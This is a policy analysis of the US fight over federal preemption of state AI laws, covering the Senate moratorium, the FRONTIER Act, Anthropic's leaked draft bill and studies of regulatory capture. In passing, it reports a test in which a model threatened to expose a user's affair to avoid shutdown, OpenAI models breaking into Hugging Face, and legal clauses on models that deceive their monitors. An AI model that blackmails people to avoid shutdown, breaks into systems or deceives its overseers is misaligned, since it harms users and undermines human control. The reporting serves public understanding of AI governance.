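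Four Republican votes would have been enough to remove the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly signed a letter asking their leader to drop it, and two other Republicans had expressed doubts. On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and images. But the new text also required that state laws not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which could have exposed the exempted laws to challenge.

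Blackburn withdrew from the agreement the next day. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, then offered the amendment that removed the whole provision, and even Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

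The 99 to 1 vote overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium. Until Blackburn changed her mind, its supporters had a realistic chance of keeping a five-year version. Once it was clear they would lose, they had little reason to go on record in favour of it.

### Amodei's essay and the other opponents

In early June, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, Amodei published an essay against it in the New York Times. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes it at length. Amodei sympathised with the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument", because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. To illustrate the risks, he described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down.

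Amodei asked Congress and the White House for a national transparency standard that would make developers publish their policies for testing models and reducing risks. He did not object to preemption in principle. Under his proposal, states could pass similar, narrow laws in the meantime, and the national standard could then supersede them.

Amodei's essay appeared before the vote, and the Senate struck the moratorium, as he wanted. But many others also opposed the moratorium, and most of them had more influence over Republican senators, who could ignore a technology executive more safely than the governor of their own state. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement by its Democrats, credits 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation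 to the Center for American Progress. It does not mention Amodei or Anthropic.

Blackburn's decision mattered most, and her reasons differed from Amodei's. She feared that the moratorium would let companies release AI systems that target children or make deepfakes, according to MeriTalk. Child-safety groups were making the same argument. Amodei's essay was mainly about dangerous behaviour in advanced models, and no part of his proposed transparency standard appeared in the budget bill.

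The essay probably helped opponents of the moratorium somewhat by making the industry look divided, but the Senate would almost certainly have removed the moratorium without it. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* attacked the essay as an established company's attempt to burden its rivals. That motive is possible, but the transparency rules Amodei proposed would also have bound Anthropic.

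### The defence bill and Trump's order

Supporters tried again with the defence bill for fiscal year 2026, from which negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act. That attempt also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" executive order instead.

The order, signed on 11 December, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order also directed officials to recommend a preemption law to Congress.

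An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't cancel a state law. State laws stay in force while the Justice Department sues, and the department has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal statute already forbids them. The president can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress has allowed. National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI, a leading supporter of preemption, had acknowledged the basic problem in its footnote nine months earlier.

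A federal statute overrides conflicting state laws directly, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. It can specify which state laws it overrides and replace them with federal duties, and a company can rely on it as a defence in court. A later president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, but would need Congress to repeal a statute. The December order may have discouraged some state legislators, but it did not stop Illinois from enacting SB 315 seven months later.

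On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a four-page framework, to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the framework "thin on details".

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It had four other sponsors from both parties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the draft would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, and would "federalize" the frontier safety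 laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The federal draft would override California's SB 53 while copying much of it. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and the draft has the same revenue threshold as SB 53, the same casualty and damage figures for defining a catastrophic risk, and the same deadlines for reporting incidents.

In other respects the draft is stricter than any of the three state laws:

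- Outside auditors would check large developers twice a year, where Illinois requires one audit a year.
- The auditors would judge whether a safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer followed it.
- Penalties could reach $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

CAISI would license the auditors and receive their results, and the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years.

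The draft's override is closer to what companies had requested in March 2025 than the moratorium was. Andreessen Horowitz and TechNet had asked for preemption of state rules on developing models, and TechNet had wanted national standards to follow. But the 2024 report of the task force that Obernolte co-chaired also combined preemption with a federal standard, so the idea need not have come from a company. The draft also makes audits compulsory, whereas OpenAI had requested a voluntary system. By the definitions used here, the draft partly adopted the companies' requests, but there is only moderate evidence that the requests caused this.

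An industry nonprofit, the ITI Institute, had taken a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and meetings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The aides returned four days before the draft came out, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). The trip is good evidence that the companies had access to aides, but not that they influenced the draft, since aides must have written most of its 269 pages before the trip.

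The institute's parent, a trade group for large technology companies, praised the draft and said it looked forward to advancing "preemptive federal AI legislation". NetChoice, another trade group, supported the general effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and worried about trade secrets.

Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but did not think its protections justified overriding state laws. Preemption also became an issue in other federal proposals of 2026, including the FRONTIER Act and a bill that Anthropic drafted.

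### Money in the 2026 elections

Supporters and opponents of preemption also spent heavily on the congressional elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and campaigned for light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

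A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not use the money for elections. But a grant for other work can still free up other donors' money for campaigns.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of that went to one primary, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

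Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's side had spent more, and it isn't clear that the advertising decided the result. Because both candidates favoured AI safety rules, Bores's defeat did little for preemption. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

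Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election and spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. In the competitive South Carolina Senate race, two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

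The results don't prove that AI money hurt these candidates. Many Republicans would have lost even without the money, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voters were also angry about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day.

Campaign money can influence a bill without electing anyone if legislators fear that super PACs will spend against them. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs get much of their power in Congress from this fear, and that their losses have weakened that power. The same is probably true of Leading the Future, which finished with just over $20 million. No public evidence connects its spending to a change in the wording of a federal bill.

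Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Because a House Democratic commission has rejected a draft with twice-yearly audits, companies may have to accept stricter duties to get a federal law that overrides state laws.

### One national rule or many state ones

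The case for a national rule is strongest for frontier models. A developer trains a model once and releases it across the country, so a California rule affects how it builds models for people who can't vote there. The most serious risks involve weapons and cyberattacks, on which the federal government has classified information and expertise that states lack. Frazier similarly testified to the House that threats to national security and the economy make frontier models a federal matter. A national rule could also be stronger than the state laws it replaced, as the Great American AI Act would be in several respects.

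The cost of complying with many different laws is a weaker argument for overriding the frontier safety laws, because the three states already impose such similar duties. When asked for state AI laws that contradict one another, Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute cited 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Different definitions add legal work, but a company can still obey every law at once, usually by following the strictest one.

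Opponents' best argument is that Congress rarely passes its own rules to replace the state laws it overrides. California passed a data privacy law in 2018 despite warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and Wiener noted in 2024 that Congress still had not passed a national one. He also accused companies of asking for federal rules while lobbying against them in Washington. In the United States, only states have enacted binding safety duties for frontier developers, and they can respond to a new danger while Congress is deadlocked. Carson argued that Congress should set a minimum and let states add to it, whereas the Great American AI Act would bar states from exceeding the federal minimum.

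This argument is decisive against the 2025 moratorium, which would have stopped state enforcement for ten years and offered nothing in return. It is weaker against the 2026 draft, whose audits would go beyond anything the states require. The draft's main weakness is that CAISI, which would license the auditors, would lose its powers three years after enactment unless Congress acted. The override would expire on a similar schedule, so states could legislate again, but only at about the time federal licensing of auditors ended.

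## Anthropic's draft bill and the federal bills of 2026

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress worked on two bills to regulate frontier models directly. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, while three senators negotiated a separate bill in private. Anthropic wrote its own draft and gave it to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. All three proposals included a way to stop a dangerous model, which the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois lack. None of the proposals had become law by early December.

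The leak lets anyone compare Anthropic's draft bill with what the company had said it wanted and with a bill that was already before Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act, the broader discussion draft from June. Jay Obernolte introduced the bill with five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

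Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model. It must also tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and follow it. An outside auditor would check each year that it had done so.
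- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an evaluator that Commerce has licensed. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the company's framework and practices were adequate.

The evaluator judges adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure either, so much would depend on Commerce's rules and the evaluator's judgement.

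If an evaluator decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can order the developer to stop or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it. Apart from constitutional challenges, the developer can't go to court until the final order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

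The same section would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Institute for Law & AI wrote afterward that the decision, wise or not, made federal legislation "an urgent necessity". The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented the withdrawal, because officials could have given a different reason for it.

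FRONTIER would override state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but its override has no expiry date, unlike the June draft's. Under FRONTIER, states could not impose new duties on developers for disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risks. State attorneys general could receive the developers' federal reports and sue for the federal penalties. The June draft protected employees who are whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but FRONTIER does not.

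FRONTIER reverses two changes that California's legislature made to SB 53's incident-reporting rules in the bill's final weeks. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

### Where the companies stood, and how far the bill got

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals in June that show where each company would probably disagree with FRONTIER. OpenAI's plan relies on outside evaluators who cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). FRONTIER appears to go further, because its evaluators can't block a release themselves but can make a referral that leads the Secretary to block it. Anthropic wanted the government to have some power to block models. It also wanted a compute threshold one-tenth of FRONTIER's, but 15 days to report an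 incident instead of FRONTIER's 72 hours.

In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had helped release the June draft, called for a committee to mark up the bill in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

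### From a policy framework to a leaked draft

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, six days after the Great American AI Act draft came out. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released the same day as the framework, Amodei argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. He wanted the government to require safety tests and to have legal authority to block dangerous releases. Mandatory tests would go beyond Trump's order on early access, which was voluntary. Amodei's ideas went "far beyond anything" then under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

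Anthropic's framework (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and annually either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months, have an independent evaluator review it, and protect their models and training systems from theft.

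Anthropic was less definite about how the government should block a model and listed options. An agency might impose restrictions itself or have to sue for them. In an emergency, the agency could act first, and the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Anthropic took firmer positions on evaluators and preemption. It warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It opposed preemption unless Congress enacted a federal regime at least as strict as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

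Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that policymakers then wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his explanation at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language and that Anthropic shared it with a few offices already working on the subject. He said it did not include everything the company hoped would become law.

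The draft was unfinished. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page document marked "Privileged & Confidential" and last edited on 29 September. It had three possible titles and an empty findings section, and many penalties and time limits were blank or in brackets. The text never names Anthropic, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it, but Cimino had already acknowledged it as the company's.

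### The draft and FRONTIER compared

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe the draft's main provisions. The table compares these provisions, along with details from Rijo, to the text of FRONTIER.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
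| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | $5 billion over three years, plus $10 billion in AI spending | $500 million |
| Who may evaluate | Organisations that Commerce licenses after checking their independence and methods | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| How often | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
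| Who may block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce petitions it |
| What they must show | An imminent catastrophic risk, with only a preliminary determination needed for the first 45 days | A foreseeable and imminent risk, which Commerce must prove to a judge who owes it no deference |
| Size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
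| Security | Developers publish how they protect model weights, and report thefts | Stronger security rules, with provisions on containment failures and automated AI research |
| State laws overridden | New duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting | The same subjects, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Updating the rules | Commerce sets minimum standards for safety frameworks and evaluators, and reviews the framework standards yearly | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

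FRONTIER would let Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic's framework points out that dangerous models may take less computing power to train in future. If that happens, a compute threshold that can only rise will miss some of them.

### A dangerous model under Anthropic's draft

Suppose an imaginary developer, Northgate, has released a model that Anthropic's draft bill covers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the evaluator that Northgate chose and pays concludes that users can easily bypass the model's safeguards and get expert help with growing and spreading a lethal virus, and it judges the danger to be imminent.

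1. The evaluator has 72 hours to report the danger to the Commerce Department, so it must do so by 9 a.m. on Thursday.
2. Commerce decides whether to act. It can't suspend the model itself, and neither can any other agency under the draft.
3. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it petitions the federal court in Washington. It has to make its own detailed case and cannot simply rely on the evaluator's conclusion.
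4. The judge decides whether the risk is foreseeable and imminent, and whether it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also come from a listed source, such as a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
5. The judge must also consider how a blocking order would harm Northgate, its users and the public.
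6. If Commerce wins, the court suspends the model for an initial 45 days. If it loses, the model stays available.

Northgate's lawyers would probably concentrate on the word "imminent". They could argue that a user would still need a laboratory, rare materials and months of work. Commerce would have to answer this argument even if everyone agreed the model's advice was accurate. Northgate could keep offering the model until the judge acted. The draft left many time limits open, so nobody can say how long that would be.

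Under FRONTIER, the evaluator's deadline would be the same, but the Secretary could stop the model on Thursday morning. Northgate would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

Both texts would fail to stop some serious harms. For example, a model that was about to help criminals steal $900 million without injuring anyone would fall below the threshold in each.

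### The critics' case

Most of the draft's critics had wanted Anthropic to push for a strong law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that evaluators would not need a license, and predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His objection is hard to answer because Anthropic itself had described the same danger in June and proposed ways to prevent it. The draft bars payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed.

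Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Commerce must prove a catastrophic danger before the judge can block anything, so the imbalance matters less than it first appears. But a judge who was unsure whether the danger was imminent would have a list of reasons to refuse, without a similar list of reasons to block the model.

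Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. At present a state could try to stop one under its own laws. The draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk and would create a demanding federal procedure instead.

Hashim mainly objected that the law could not adapt. Commerce could not write stricter rules for evaluators and states could not write their own, so only Congress could respond to a new danger. He noted that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, had recently said that AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help as early as 2027. A company that expects such rapid change has little excuse for proposing rules that only a new statute can update. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal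 system that can change over time.

Hashim also objected to the timing. FRONTIER's sponsors had written their bill before the Hugging Face break-in and the summer's other incidents made AI safety a prominent political issue, while Anthropic was circulating a weaker text afterward. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought congressional offices might treat the draft as a template, so he saw it as a bad sign even if Anthropic privately wanted more. Legislators have reason to assume that a company's draft includes most of what it will insist on.

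Critics suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself. Mowshowitz wrote that the company seemed to worry more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. The forced withdrawal of its models gave Anthropic a legitimate reason for that worry and for wanting an independent judge involved, so the court procedure alone doesn't prove that business interests prevailed. The weak rules for evaluators are better evidence for the critics' view, because weakening those rules doesn't protect a developer from an arbitrary government.

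Even Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on FRONTIER in its security rules and its provisions on containment failures and automated AI research. The draft's lower thresholds would also cover more models and smaller companies.

### Cimino's reply

Cimino accepted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said Anthropic wanted to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and liability under state common law. But he added that any workable proposal had to address preemption, because some members of Congress would not support a bill that placed no limits on state or federal regulation.

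He said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can for urgent workplace dangers. He thought judges should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. He also agreed that the standard could not be so high that the government never used the power.

Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are a poor comparison for irreversible harms. He also noted that under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He thinks the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. FRONTIER is much closer to this approach, although it too requires advance notice when there is time.

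Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That would leave in place the power the government used against Anthropic in June. Cimino's account is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's statement that no other agency or official could suspend a model under the draft. A court might distinguish between limiting foreign access and suspending a model for everyone, but the June order to limit foreign access led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone.

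He defended the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion by saying, correctly, that they came directly from California law. But California uses those figures to decide which risks developers must assess and disclose, while the draft uses them to decide when a court may stop a model. A threshold that works for a disclosure rule may be too high for an emergency power. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the figures.

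### Amodei's essay on pacing, and his statement in December

After the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei published another essay, "We must pace the frontier". The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development within a few days of one another, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Anthropic's draft bill would let a court suspend a particular model that was about to cause a catastrophe, but it would not slow the development of more capable ones. Cimino said this was because the ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language.

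That explains why the draft didn't include them, but not why it was weaker on evaluators and preemption than the June framework. Anthropic had published those proposals more than three months before the draft's last edit.

Amodei discussed the draft on 7 December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that his team had written it because some congressional offices asked, that it was less than a formal bill, and that he had not read it. He acknowledged mistakes and said the team had gone beyond its task. He also called the preemption wording too broad and said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

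His account of how the draft came about is consistent with Cimino's, and the blanks in the text support his description of it as unfinished. It is still surprising that he hadn't read it, since he says he wrote most of Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 himself. Congressional staff could not have known that the text lacked his approval. To an office trying to work out what Anthropic would accept, a draft from the company's federal affairs team probably mattered more than an essay by its chief executive.

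Amodei had also changed his position on preemption. The June framework allowed federal law to replace state rules on a few specified subjects if the federal law was strong enough. A federal floor would let states go beyond federal requirements even on those subjects, which neither the draft nor FRONTIER allows. This brings him closer to the position of Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

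### The Senate talks

The Senate negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In early September, people following the talks told Semafor that the senators' AI safety bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a resigning Anthropic researcher's warnings about human extinction had alarmed some lawmakers.

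The senators had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms that two Senate aides and others had described to Reuters. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

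The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz had cancelled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, but said in September that his committee might hold one.

A duty of care would be a bigger change than another disclosure law like SB 53, because a regulator or court could ask whether a company had done enough. Anthropic supported a similar duty in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. Without a Senate text, nobody can tell whether the senators borrowed from that proposal.

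By late October, the three senators had been close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a Punchbowl report. If the report is correct, it is stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than anything in the company's draft, because delaying a deal between the majority leader and a senior Democrat takes real bargaining power. But a single report from unnamed sources is limited evidence, and negotiators sometimes blame an outsider for problems among themselves.

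The dispute may have been about whether a judge must approve before the government blocks a model. Anthropic's draft would require that approval, whereas the senators were considering letting the government block the model and the company sue afterwards. When control of the Senate changes in January, Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that let them schedule votes and markups.

### Does any bill contain a company's wording?

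Some of FRONTIER's language closely resembles Anthropic's framework. Both require developers to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert their monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Both took the clause almost unchanged from SB 53, so the resemblance need not mean that FRONTIER copied Anthropic. FRONTIER's compute threshold also uses the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which appeared in Biden's 2023 executive order before California reused it.

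The leaked draft was last edited more than two months after FRONTIER was introduced, so it also can't have been a source for the bill as introduced, unless Anthropic had given offices a much earlier version. Both texts give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, allow an initial suspension of up to 45 days and send disputes to the federal district court in Washington. Anthropic's June framework has none of these details, so the company's drafters may well have copied them from FRONTIER and then moved the decision from the Secretary to a judge.

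Anthropic has a better claim to some influence on the idea of blocking models. In June, its framework proposed temporary restrictions for "imminent catastrophic risks", at a time when Axios considered such powers well outside the current debate. Six weeks later, FRONTIER included provisional orders for the same kind of risk. But the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two days after the framework came out, which gave legislators a separate reason to write a formal procedure. FRONTIER also gave the Secretary broad discretion, whereas Anthropic had suggested several ways to limit it. None of the sponsors has publicly credited the company, so the evidence that it caused the change is weak to moderate.

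The closest match to Anthropic's wording is in a list of demands from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both organizations wrote that, outside a few specified functions, federal law "should not be read to occupy the field of AI regulation", and the surrounding sentences are nearly identical. Very likely one copied the other or both used a common source, but it is unclear who wrote the passage first. FRONTIER does not contain the passage.

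## What studies of industry influence have found

Comparing two versions of a bill can show that a company's words entered it, but not how often this happens or whether it harmed the public. Researchers have studied those questions using interviews, news reports and lobbying records. Their studies describe many ways companies try to influence AI policy, but none measures how often the attempts succeed. Several use the term regulatory capture, which means influence that leads policy to serve an industry at the public's expense.

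### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). The usual explanation is that a few companies gain a lot while everyone else loses a little. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and earns five companies $20 million each, hardly any customers will write to a legislator, but each company can easily pay for lobbyists. In Stigler's model, established companies want strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because these keep new competitors out.

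Dickinson, a law professor, uses this theory to argue against new AI laws. He would rely on general laws about fraud, injury and contracts, which big technology companies have less chance to shape. But a company can also use its influence to prevent or weaken a rule, and a company that wants no new rules would be content with Dickinson's proposal.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of capture that covers weak rules as well as strict ones. A policy counts as capture if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that legislators wrote without help from companies is not capture, and neither is a company's successful request that improves a law. Lobbying therefore may or may not lead to capture.

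The definition also allows for expertise that only companies have. Only Anthropic, for example, could tell California's legislators how hard its own safety framework had been to apply, though it used that experience to argue for weaker enforcement. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a similar case, in which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to a hearing, where they gave Congress "genuinely helpful information" along with points that suited the company.

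Using a company's information is not capture if the resulting rule serves the public, but people disagree about which rules do. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, competitiveness and preventing harm. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the SB 1047 amendments were capture even if they agreed on every fact about them.

### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

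Wei and colleagues made an early map of the channels that companies use. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with experts from government, research and civil society. Most worked in the United States. After discussing what companies wanted, the interviewees looked at a table of possible channels and said which ones mattered most in AI policy. The final list had 15 channels, and experts named these six most often:

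| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or promoting researchers who already agree |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only favourable ones |
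| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to famous or technically expert people |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage, for example through sponsored articles |

The interviewees gave several examples of agenda-setting. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. They also published voluntary safety policies, which experts worried would set the agenda for later laws. SB 53 later made safety frameworks compulsory, though the companies' example was not the only likely reason. Wei and colleagues say this kind of agenda-setting is not always harmful.

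Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as in Stigler's model, and one of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. But the former congressional staffer thought large companies might want their existing practices made law so that rivals would have to match them. Critics have accused Anthropic of the same motive.

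Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Only four called donations and gifts an important channel of influence, but the interviews took place before AI super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections.

The researchers also did not choose interviewees at random, and they left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The prepared table may have suggested some of the answers. A count of 15 out of 17 shows how many experts thought a channel was important but doesn't measure how many laws it changed.

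The map also covers only companies, although its authors acknowledge that other interests influence policy too. They did the study at RAND, and a search limited to company channels would have missed RAND's own influence on Biden's executive order.

### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles. The researchers, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon, first spent ten months discussing news reports and reading earlier work on industries such as tobacco and oil. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of influence in five groups. Two people then labelled each article separately and settled their differences by discussion.

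Of the 100 articles, 75 were Reuters reports found through a search around four events: the trilogues on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing articles about regulation and capture. But the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes all 100 as coverage of the four events.

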